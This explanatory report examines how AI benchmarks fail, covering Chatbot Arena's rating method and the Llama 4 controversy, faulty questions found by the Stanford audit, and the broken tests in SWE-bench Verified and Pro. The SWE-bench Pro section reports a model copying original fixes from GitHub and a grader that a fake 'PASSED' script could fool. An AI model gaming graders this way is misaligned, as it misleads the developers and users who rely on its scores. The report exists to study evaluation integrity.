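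A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a question and receives two answers side by side, from "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor then presses one of four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The site chooses the two models and reveals their names only after the vote.

### From votes to ratings

A model's share of wins would be a poor score, because a model that meets weak opponents wins more often. The Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. Each chatbot has a rating R, and the chance that A beats B is

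P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)).

Software finds the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. A lead of 10 points means winning 51.4% of votes, a lead of 100 points means 64%, and a lead of 400 means 91%. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A's rating is 200 points above C's. The formula then predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two. Adding 100 points to every model's rating would change no prediction, so a rating measures a model only relative to other models, unlike a score such as 80% correct.

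Many Arena questions repeat, which gives developers a way to prepare for them despite features that help protect against gaming. Visitors ask whatever they like, so there is no fixed list of questions to leak, and model names are hidden, so nobody can vote for a famous brand. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 197,217 questions that the Arena had sent to models from Cohere, the AI company where most of the team worked. In an average month, about a fifth were duplicates or near-duplicates, and 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. Even without exact repeats, practice on last month's questions can prepare a model for the kind of question people will ask next month, as with GSM8K.

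### Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta released the model Llama 4 Maverick. Its launch text, which the blogger Simon Willison reproduced, advertised an "experimental chat version" with an Arena rating of 1417. That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The version that people could download was different, and it came 32nd when the Arena rated it, according to a user's post in TechEdt's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. AINews reports that it finished below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

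In a statement that Willison (2025) also reposted, the Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Arena released over 2,000 of its battles for public inspection. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the answers as long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Meta replied that it experiments with many variants and had optimised this one "for conversationality". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. But Meta did not say that the rating didn't apply to the free version.

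Luck is unlikely to explain a fall of thirty places between two versions that wrote so differently. Voters probably preferred the experimental version, so its rating may have been accurate, but the public could not download that version.

### Private tests

Meta had also tested many other versions on the Arena under code names. To find them, Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and prompted the hidden models to identify themselves. They attributed 27 private models to Meta, ten to Google and seven to Amazon, and found none from academic laboratories. These counts are approximate because a model's answer about its origin can be wrong. For example, several models that identified themselves as ChatGPT were the Arena's own experiments.

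They based their other charges on combined records of about 2 million battles and 243 public models. The table lists their main charges alongside Arena's reply and the rules Arena (2026) published on 30 April.

| Charge | Reply in 2025 | Rules in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A few companies could test many variants and publish only the best | The policy had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone | Developers may test several variants and get the results privately |
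| This inflates ratings | The effect is small and fades as new votes arrive | A rating stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted after release |
| Large companies' models appear in more battles | The best models appear more often to improve the user experience | Chances are "typically uniform", with increases for new and leading models |
| Training on Arena data raises scores | The experiment used an AI judge and no human votes | The Arena still shares conversation data from private tests with developers |
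| The Arena had in effect retired 205 models but listed only 47 | It would mark retired models explicitly | A public list records all retired models |

Each side is partly right on the first charge. The policy that LMSYS (2024) published did let developers test unreleased models anonymously, withdraw them and see the results privately. Until its reply, however, the Arena had not promised to state explicitly that developers could test several variants. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every variant's score and to cap the number of variants, for example at three at a time, but it has done neither.

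### The best of 27

A developer's gain from publishing only its best result depends on luck and on how much the variants differ. Suppose 27 variants are equally good, and each rating has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The chance that all 27 errors stay below x standard deviations is Φ(x)²⁷, where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. This chance reaches one half at about x = 1.95, and the largest error averages 2.0 standard deviations. If the developer publishes only the best result, that rating will on average be about 20 points above the variant's true rating.

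According to Singh and colleagues, the standard deviation of the error is about 347/√n points after n votes between equally strong models. That is 10 points after about 1,200 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. The table shows the average excess in points.

| Equally good variants | After 1,200 votes each | After 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 9.8 |
| 27 | 20.0 | 12.7 |
| 50 | 22.5 | 14.3 |

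The Arena's estimate for 50 variants and 3,000 votes is about 11 points, close to the 14 in the table. Singh and colleagues multiply the error by √(2 ln N) for N variants. This gives nearly 18 points here, but the formula overstates the effect unless N is extremely large.

They also submitted the same Cohere model to the Arena twice, under different names. The two copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. The Arena objected that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who can discard the lower rating still benefits from that noise.

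Real variants also differ in quality. Suppose their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. The published ratings then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or 22.4 points, and the best of 27 appears about 45 points better than the average variant. Four fifths of the variance comes from real differences, so about 36 of those points are real and 9 are luck. The developer gains more than in the first example, but the published rating is less inflated.

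The simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, although one passage still mentions 100 points from ten. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical reply that argues the Arena's side, objects that this gain mixes random error with the choice of a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. The objection is sound on inflation, but it doesn't answer the complaint about fairness, since a developer with one entry can lose to a slightly weaker rival with 27.

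New votes after release reduce the effect of luck on a model's rating. If the Arena adds 2,000 new votes to the original 1,200, a lucky excess of 20 points falls to 7.5. In its 2025 reply, the Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the model's rating would stay provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. The 2026 rules cover every privately tested model but require only "enough" new votes. More votes do not remove the advantage a developer gains by picking the variant that voters like best.

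Nobody outside Meta can say how much it gained from choosing which result to publish. Singh and colleagues never saw the private variants' ratings, and Meta may have chosen among the variants for reasons other than their ratings or meant some of them for different products.

### Who gets the questions

Private tests also give developers data, because each battle sends them a real user's question. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. The Arena disputed a figure of 8.8% for open models because that figure excluded open-weight models such as Llama. It put the share at 40.9%, which is close to the 38.6% total of the paper's shares for open-weight and fully open-source models.

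They disagree more about how useful the data is. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a small Cohere model three times, with the same amount of training but a different share of Arena data each time. GPT-4o then compared the model's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users.

| Arena data in training | Wins against Llama on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
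|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly, so Singh and colleagues conclude that the gain is specific to the Arena. The Arena's objection to the AI judge has some merit, even though ArenaHard's ranking of models correlates at 98.6% with the Arena's. That correlation was measured on existing models and might weaken once developers train for ArenaHard. MMLU is also a narrow check, because a model could become more helpful in conversation without getting better at multiple-choice questions.

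How the Arena chooses models for battles also affects the ranking. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the site's founders proposed picking the pairs whose results would reduce uncertainty most. Singh and colleagues saw no sign of this in practice, and on one day OpenAI's GPT-4.5 appeared in 34 of the 100 battles they collected. In September 2025, LMArena's rules (2025) still gave higher-rated models more battles. The Arena says it reweights votes to keep ratings unbiased. But reweighting can't replace missing votes, and a retired model keeps a rating based on the questions people asked before it was retired. The share of questions in English fell from over 80% in April 2023 to about half by January 2025, so a retired model that was good at Russian or Chinese may now be rated too low.

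### Style

Maverick's emoticons suggest that presentation can sway voters, which more votes can't fix. Visitors usually don't know the answers to the questions they ask, and may choose the reply that looks more thorough. Surge AI, a company that sells data to AI developers, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It argues that voters prefer impressive answers to correct ones, a conclusion in which it has a commercial interest. The 52% figure doesn't mean that half the votes were wrong, because careful judges also disagree when two answers are about equally good.

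In 2026 the Arena began turning some ordinary chats into battles, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records two biases in the resulting votes. Users favoured the answer on the left, and they also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. The Arena corrected for both by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate how much each bias shifts the vote.

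The Arena's style-controlled ranking uses the same method for length and for formatting such as headings, bold type and lists. If longer answers win 57% of votes between otherwise equal models, the fit attributes about 50 points to length, and a model that always writes the longer answer loses roughly that much in the adjusted ranking. The correction covers only features that somebody thought to measure, so it would miss flattery. It can also go too far, because a long answer sometimes wins by explaining more.

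Style-controlled scores still measure preference, with some influences removed. In 2026, the Arena added a factuality score based on extracting checkable claims from answers and verifying them, according to Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی*. This addresses the worry about construct validity more directly, because a false claim counts as false however well it is presented.

### The Arena in late 2026

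By August 2026, the text ranking covered 394 models and 7.9 million votes, Mehr News reports. ITHome's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) gives the standings for 12–18 October. Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 1525 points, Claude Opus 5.5 followed with 1507, and the tenth model had 1494. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the leader would beat the tenth model in about 54% of battles. Only 13 points separated second place from tenth, less than the 20 points that the best of 27 equally good variants gains by luck. The Arena is still good evidence of which model people prefer when the gap is large, but very little when models near the top are one place apart.

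The Arena now sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. When LMArena (2026) announced $150 million in new funding in January, it said it works with OpenAI, Google and xAI, among others. It has since raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, and its annual revenue rate reached $100 million in June, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*. None of this is evidence that customers get better ratings. Outsiders can check part of the Arena's work because it publishes its ranking code and some of its votes, but it doesn't publish the results of private tests.

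The Arena has also begun to measure more than votes. Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks models on longer tasks, using signals such as whether users download the resulting files or have to correct the model. In October the Arena added an Alignment Index, which counts failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. Developers will have reason to optimise for these signals too, and the Arena has already had to revise two of them. For instance, models earned credit on its steerability score for fixing a mistake after a user corrected them, but not for getting the task right the first time.

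## The Stanford audit: faulty questions across many benchmarks

Unlike Chatbot Arena, most benchmarks have an answer key, and the key can be wrong. A question can also be ambiguous, or the grading software can reject a correct answer because of its format. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford group that includes Koyejo used methods from educational testing to search nine benchmarks for such faults. The study does not show that one benchmark in twenty is invalid, although the press account of it made that claim.

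### How the method flags a question

People usually report a model's average score as if it summed up the model's ability. Truong and colleagues show that if the average really does capture everything the answers reveal about ability, the chance that model i answers question j correctly must be

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − zⱼ))),

where θᵢ is the model's ability and zⱼ the question's difficulty. This is the Rasch model, a standard tool of educational testing. It implies that a more able model is more likely to succeed on every question, so models that get one question right should also do better on any other.

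A wrong answer key breaks this pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 models take a multiple-choice test and 40 of them get a sound question right. A second question has the wrong answer in its key. The better models choose the correct option and lose the point, while weaker models guess and sometimes pick the option in the key. Say 2 of the 40 models that got the sound question right earn the point on the second, and 10 of the other 40 do. Then 2 models are scored right on both questions, 30 are scored wrong on both, 38 are scored right only on the sound question, and 10 only on the faulty one. The correlation between the two questions is negative because it has the same sign as 2 × 30 − 38 × 10 = −320.

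Truong and colleagues use models' answers from HELM, a public leaderboard run by Stanford. For each pair of questions, they compute the tetrachoric correlation, which treats each right or wrong answer as a hidden continuous score that fell above or below a cut-off. They then average each question's correlations with all the others and rank the questions from most suspicious (lowest average) to least. Experts read the top 50 in each benchmark.

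| Benchmark | Questions | Models | Who checked the flagged questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 997 | 90 | A psychologist who specialises in mathematics tests |
| MMLU, high-school mathematics | 271 | 79 | The same psychologist |
| AIR-Bench (AI safety rules) | 5,693 | 41 | One of its authors |
| ThaiExam | 560 | 40 | A native Thai speaker |
| MedQA (medical board exams) | 998 | 91 | Two licensed medical professionals |
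| MMLU, clinical knowledge | 252 | 79 | The same two |
| MMLU, professional medicine | 261 | 79 | The same two |
| OpenbookQA (common sense) | 500 | 91 | The team, using sources such as Wikipedia |
| MMLU, five other subjects | 565 | 79 | The team, using sources such as Wikipedia |

The faults varied widely. Some medical questions referred to a missing photograph or chart. In ThaiExam, scanning software had misread the Thai numeral for seven in the original exam as a three, leaving a question with no correct option. An AIR-Bench prompt in Australian slang asked for a story about a scheming "bird", meaning a woman, and models that wrote about actual birds got better safety scores.

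A language model can reduce the experts' work. It receives the question, the official answer and several models' responses, then judges whether the question is valid and gives a short reason for the expert to check. Truong and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's o1 on the first 100 questions of GSM8K and report a precision of 98%. About 30 of the 100 questions were faulty, 28 of them because of grading errors. HELM's grader took the last number in a response as the answer, even if that number only repeated a figure from the question. It also rejected correct answers in equivalent formats, as in the earlier "$5" example.

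The statistics miss some faults. If the answer key is wrong and every model fails the question, there is no correlation to compute. If the strongest models have memorised the wrong key, the question looks sound. The method can also flag a good question that needs a different skill from the rest of the test. Educational testers usually have thousands of varied test-takers, but Truong and colleagues had at most 91 models, many trained on similar data.

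### What the 84% and the 5% refer to

The 84% figure comes from the benchmark with the highest hit rate, where experts found real faults in 42 of the 50 most suspicious questions. But Stanford HAI reported it as the precision across all nine benchmarks. It doesn't mean that 84% of all questions are faulty, since the experts read only 450 of about 10,100.

The 5% figure refers to questions in GSM8K. Truong and colleagues took it from *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), in which Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues sampled questions from fifteen older benchmarks and read each one that at least one leading model got wrong. The press account applied the figure to "thousands of benchmarks", but Truong and colleagues examined only nine, four of which are parts of MMLU.

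Even for GSM8K, 5% looks too low. In Vendrow and colleagues' own table, 27 of the 300 sampled questions (9%) were badly written or had the wrong answer. Truong and colleagues, using the same project's labels, count 88 invalid questions out of 997, also about 9%. The psychologist then found another 16 invalid questions. In one faulty question, a farmer has ten stalls and later divides his cows among "the twenty stalls".

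### When faulty questions change a ranking

Suppose a benchmark marks every answer wrong on 10% of its questions. A model that would score 95% on sound questions gets 0.9 × 95 = 85.5%, and a model that would score 90% gets 81%. Both scores are too low, but the ranking stays the same, and the gap shrinks only from 5 points to 4.5.

The order changes if the fault affects only one of the two models. If the grader rejects the first model's way of writing prices on 10% of questions but accepts the second model's, the scores are 85.5% and 90%. Something like this probably happened to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, which rose from third from the bottom on GSM8K to second from the top after the revision. The format of its answers is the most likely reason, since most of the faults in the sample of 100 questions concerned grading.

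Faulty questions also matter more when scores are near the maximum, because the real differences between models are small there. For example, two models might correctly answer 272 and 270 of the 273 sound questions on a test that also has 27 ambiguous ones. If each model has a 50% chance of matching the answer key on each ambiguous question, the weaker model will get the higher total score about a quarter of the time. If the models had instead scored 95% and 90% on the sound questions, the weaker one would almost never get the higher total.

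In most of the fifteen benchmarks that Vendrow and colleagues checked, faulty questions accounted for over half of the models' apparent failures. Some errors were real failures, even on tests with scores of about 95%, which developers often retire on the assumption that the remaining errors are noise. In early 2025, most leading models still got a simple question wrong about someone who stirs coffee with a pen, "because it got full of ink". When asked what "it" was, they did not answer that it was the coffee.

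### How many benchmarks are saturated

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks by how far apart the top five models' scores were. With s₁ as the best score, s₅ as the fifth best and n as the number of questions, their index is

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n).

R compares the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models with the gap that chance could produce. S is 1 when the two models tie and approaches 0 as they separate. S was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, hence the claim that nearly half are saturated. It was at least 0.9 for 14.

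That share depends heavily on one choice in the formula. The usual margin of error divides by n, the number of questions, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n so that a few huge benchmarks don't dominate the results. On a test of 1,000 questions where the top model scores 90% and the fifth 88%, their formula gives 0.94, or very high saturation. Dividing by n gives 0.13, which they class as low. When they tried n, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same band out of five. Dividing by n can only lower the share of saturated benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues' own definition of saturation also requires scores near the achievable maximum, but their index uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so it counts a test as saturated even when the top models all have similarly low scores.

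Keeping the test private made no detectable difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to settle the matter. Privacy also can't prevent saturation if models master the task. Older benchmarks were saturated somewhat more often (55% of those over five years old, against 43% of those under two), but this trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Larger tests were also less saturated, partly because the formula gives a larger test a lower index for any given gap.

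### A language model as auditor

The Stanford method needs answers from dozens of models. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) instead used Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect the tasks themselves, including their instructions, software and grading code. Claude inspected 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. For each task, it assessed whether most of a hypothetical group of five experienced developers, given the instructions, could reliably produce a solution that the tests accept.

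The audit found major faults in 25.7% of tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. Major fault rates ranged from 13% in mathematics to 42% in safety. In one task, an AI agent must set up an old version of Windows so that a program can control the keyboard. The grader checks only one file path for the control channel, and the instructions never mention that path.

Reviewers checked 56 of the major findings by hand, fully agreeing with 73% and at least partly agreeing with 91%. This suggests that the true rate of major faults is somewhat below 25.7%, but the auditor also misses some. It had clearly identified 14 of the 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, independently corrected. The hand-checked findings came from only twelve prominent benchmarks, so the figures for the others are less certain. In one safety benchmark, the auditor found major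 faults in 115 of 116 tasks, which could mean that one defect affects the whole set or that the auditor's criteria don't suit it.

Wang and colleagues then ran a version of the audit that also uses records of agents' attempts, and removed every task it flagged from two public leaderboards. Each leaderboard entry combines a model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and lets it work in many steps. One leaderboard is for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to real software that OpenAI has since abandoned, partly because of faulty tests. Without the flagged tasks, the leader's score on it rose from 79.2% to 90.8%. The top three kept their places, but one entry rose eight places and another fell eight.

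Those jumps are less dramatic than they sound, because after the change the entries from fourth to fifteenth place were all within 0.8 points of each other, or at most four tasks. When Wang and colleagues removed only the tasks with major faults, most entries moved by no more than two places.

The changes on Terminal-Bench 2 showed a clearer pattern. All six entries in the new top 15 that used OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex moved up, and all three that used a scaffold called ForgeCode moved down, one of them by seven places. ForgeCode's scores rose less because it had already passed more of the removed tasks. It may have been good at inferring the unstated requirements, or its makers may have tuned it to the test, and only in that case would there be reason to distrust its old rank.

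### The cost of repairs

Truong and colleagues want benchmark owners to keep checking questions after release, using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations and updating that pool every quarter. Automated checks are cheap: Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* that a language model audited 50 complex bioinformatics tasks for under $15. At 30 cents a task, auditing all 34,285 tasks in the larger study would cost about $10,000. Experts would still have to confirm the findings, and owners would have to rerun old models on the corrected test if they wanted comparable scores. Koyejo told Stanford HAI that most benchmark developers accept the need for better measurement but are often reluctant to commit to continuous upkeep.

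Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, give an economic reason for this reluctance. A benchmark's owner pays the full cost of upkeep but receives only part of the benefit, because everyone who relies on the scores gains from their accuracy, so owners invest too little. Upkeep also gets more expensive as models improve, since fewer experts can write questions that still separate the best models. Esposito and Zhang conclude that governments or similar bodies should help pay. Their evidence on the price of expert work comes from micro1, a company in that market.

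Keeping benchmark questions private helps prevent leaks, but it doesn't fix faulty questions. Truong, Wang and colleagues, a Stanford group that overlaps with the audit's, discuss private benchmarks in the position paper *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* Like the makers of the American SAT exam, they would keep a benchmark's content secret, including its questions and answers, but publish its design, meaning what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. Their case for secrecy draws on contract theory. If developers know that a score will use one of two sets of weights, but not which, they have to spread their effort over more skills.

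AI test questions are harder to keep secret than school exam questions, because testing a company's model over the internet means sending it the questions, which the company can store. Readers also have to trust the private test's owner, which may sell services to the companies it ranks. Private tests are harder to audit because outsiders can't read the questions. The owner could publish a table of which models got which questions right, without the wording, and outsiders could run the Stanford audit's statistics on it. But an expert would still need to see a question to confirm that it was faulty.

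If there were fewer and better tests, experts could give each one more attention. Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger tests with harder questions, margins of error beside the scores, and rules set in advance for when to revise or retire a benchmark. But a short list of tests gives developers more reason to find tricks that work on those few, as in the earlier example with 1,000 tests. Removing faulty questions instead of whole benchmarks preserves more variety but makes the scores somewhat less precise. Vendrow and colleagues dropped only 26 of their 300 GSM8K questions, but 86 of 250 from HotpotQA, a reading test. HotpotQA would need new questions to separate models as finely as before.

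## SWE-bench: the rise and withdrawal of a coding test

Most questions in the Stanford audit have one short answer, but a programming task can have many correct solutions. Coding benchmarks therefore usually check a model's code by running software tests on it, and those tests can be faulty too. The best-known case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs that AI companies used from 2024 as a standard measure of progress in programming. OpenAI helped build it, abandoned it in February 2026 for a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew its support for the successor less than five months later.

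### How an item is made

Carlos Jimenez and colleagues released the original SWE-bench in 2023, using twelve open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each item starts from an issue, a user's report of a bug or request for a change. Someone on the project later resolved the issue with a pull request, a proposed code change, which included unit tests (short programs that check whether code behaves as intended).

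The AI model gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and writes a change, or patch, without seeing the tests. Software then runs two groups of tests, and the patch has to pass both. The first group failed before the original fix and passed after it, so these tests should show whether the patch solves the problem. The second group passed both before and after the fix, so a failure there means the patch has broken something else.

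However, the project's programmers wrote these tests to check one particular fix, not every fix that would work. In one item, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn reports that a function ignores a setting called "copy" and asks, "Is there anything I am missing?" The original fix made the function warn users that the setting had no effect and would be removed. The test requires exactly the same wording, which the project settled on in a discussion the model can't read. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the item as nearly impossible to solve.

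OpenAI used SWE-bench in its safety policy to track how well models could work on their own, but some items were impossible to solve, which made the models look less capable than they were. OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators had 93 Python developers review 1,699 items. Three developers rated each item from 0 to 3 for vague instructions and for tests that might reject valid solutions. If any of the three gave a 2 or 3, or reported another major problem, OpenAI dropped the item. This removed 68.3% of the items, and OpenAI chose the 500 items in SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

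GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original, partly because the new set had a larger share of easy items. But scores also rose among items of similar difficulty, as expected if the review had removed impossible ones. By about August 2025 the top score was 74.9%, and six months later it was 80.9%.

### The audit of February 2026

This slower progress led OpenAI to ask whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's audit of 138 items that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each item, and another team checked any fault they reported.

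They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one task is to make a diagram-drawing tool read Python's type hints, and the tests fail unless the patch contains a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour missing from the description. One pull request had fixed three bugs, but the item's description covered only one. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

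The 59.4% applies only to the 138 items that OpenAI picked because o3 often failed them. It amounts to 82 items, or 16.4% of the full 500. Some of the other 362 may also have faulty tests, but o3 regularly solved those items, so their tests accept at least one solution a model would write.

If no model could pass the 82 faulty items, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. But Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, later wrote on Hacker News that the top score was 93.9%, which implies that a model passed about 50 of the faulty items. A model can pass a faulty item by remembering the original fix or by guessing what the project's programmers would have chosen.

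OpenAI found evidence that models remembered some of the solutions. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 items that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, needs a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each item for up to 15 turns. Because GPT-5 could see the solutions, another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed them. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact condition that the original fix had added. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of an issue and its fix when given only the item's identifier.

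All three models had therefore seen some of the items or their solutions. But OpenAI published only examples, not the share of items each model remembered or how many points this added to its score. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark "increasingly reflect how much the model was exposed" to it. This is plausible for the last few points, but the audit does not show that memorization explains much of the rise from 33% to 75%.

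### SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI, the company behind GSM1k, designed SWE-bench Pro to be harder to memorise and closer to professional work. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes 1,865 items, whose original fixes average 107 lines of code across four files. The 731 public items come from projects with copyleft licences, which require people who distribute software built on the code to share it on the same terms. Scale hoped this would discourage AI companies from training on the code. Another 276 items come from the private code of startups, and Scale keeps the rest for its own use. Experts rewrote each issue as a problem statement with a list of requirements, to make clear what the tests required.

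OpenAI recommended Pro because it had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation there. The next day, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, advised against the switch. Its author had audited 100 random items with Claude's help, and the most common fault was tests that were too lenient. In one item with a different fault, the project's programmers had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" do the same as "is one of" and had written tests to match, so a model that implemented it correctly would fail. A commenter later audited the whole public set and judged 15–24% of the items unsolvable, but got no reply after reporting this to Pro's maintainers.

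The top score on SWE-bench Pro's public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. On 8 July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the test. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public items. AI agents examined these, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of the public set). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged item, and this review found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI therefore estimates that about 30% of the set is broken. These percentages are shares of the whole public set, so the comparable figure for SWE-bench Verified is 16.4%, not 59.4%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one item whose instructions asked for a single space where the test expected two.

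Scale came closest to replying in October, when Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) released a repaired version in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. The team, from Scale and another company, Reflection AI, changed or removed 480 of the 731 items. That is 66%, more than twice OpenAI's estimate, but for 223 of those 480 the only item-specific change was to grading files, such as scripts that ran far more tests than necessary. The team discarded 89 items. Whenever they rewrote an item's instructions, a second engineer had to solve it from the new text alone.

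They also stopped models from cheating. One leading model had copied the original fixes from GitHub on 351 of the items it solved. When the team blocked GitHub, it still solved only 237 of those items, a loss equal to 16 points on the full set. The old grader also ran in the same environment as the model, so a program could get full marks by replacing Python with a script that printed "PASSED". The new grader applies the model's patch to a clean copy of the project.

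The table shows percentage scores for some of the systems, including scores on 51 items that the team released separately as a harder test.

| Model | All 642 items | 51 hard items |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4 | 98.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9 | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.2 | 88.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2 | 52.9 |

Even without the broken items and the copying, the best models solve nearly every item, so their high scores on the old version did not come mainly from those faults. But the repairs also made some items easier, because the team added requirements to the instructions that had previously appeared only in the tests. Models can also reproduce fixes from their training data even without internet access.

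### What project maintainers would accept

Unit tests check what code does, but a project's maintainers also care whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures how much this matters. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three projects in Verified to review 296 AI-written patches and decide whether they would merge them (add them to the project). The patches covered 95 items and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

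METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch, and it mixed in 47 of the original human fixes. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these fixes, although the projects had merged all of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets 50%.

Even after this adjustment, merge rates were on average 24 points below the models' test scores, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these patches were faulty only in style, while others broke other parts of the code or did not fix the bug. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work, because they had only one attempt and none of the feedback that human developers usually get.

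METR may have somewhat overestimated the gap, because it assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked 27 issues and found one where a valid patch had failed the tests, but it did not choose these issues at random, and other audits found far more tests that were too strict.

METR also expressed the results as a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time.

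| Model | Judged by tests | Judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Most Verified items are short, so these estimates are rough. METR considers only the overall difference between the columns robust. Still, the maintainers found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than the Claude models', so GPT-5's ranking on the tests may be too high.

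The trend is less certain than the level. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than merge rates, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, merge rates rose faster than test scores. METR calls this weak evidence that Verified exaggerated the speed of progress.

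### Strict tests, weak tests and scaffolds

Overly strict tests lower a model's score and weak tests raise it. These errors can offset each other, so the total can look about right even if the tests misjudge many of the model's patches. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two language models to compare each item's instructions with its tests, and flagged the item if both models judged that the tests would reject some reasonable solutions. It flagged 23% of Verified and 35% of Pro. On items that human reviewers had already classified, this method caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

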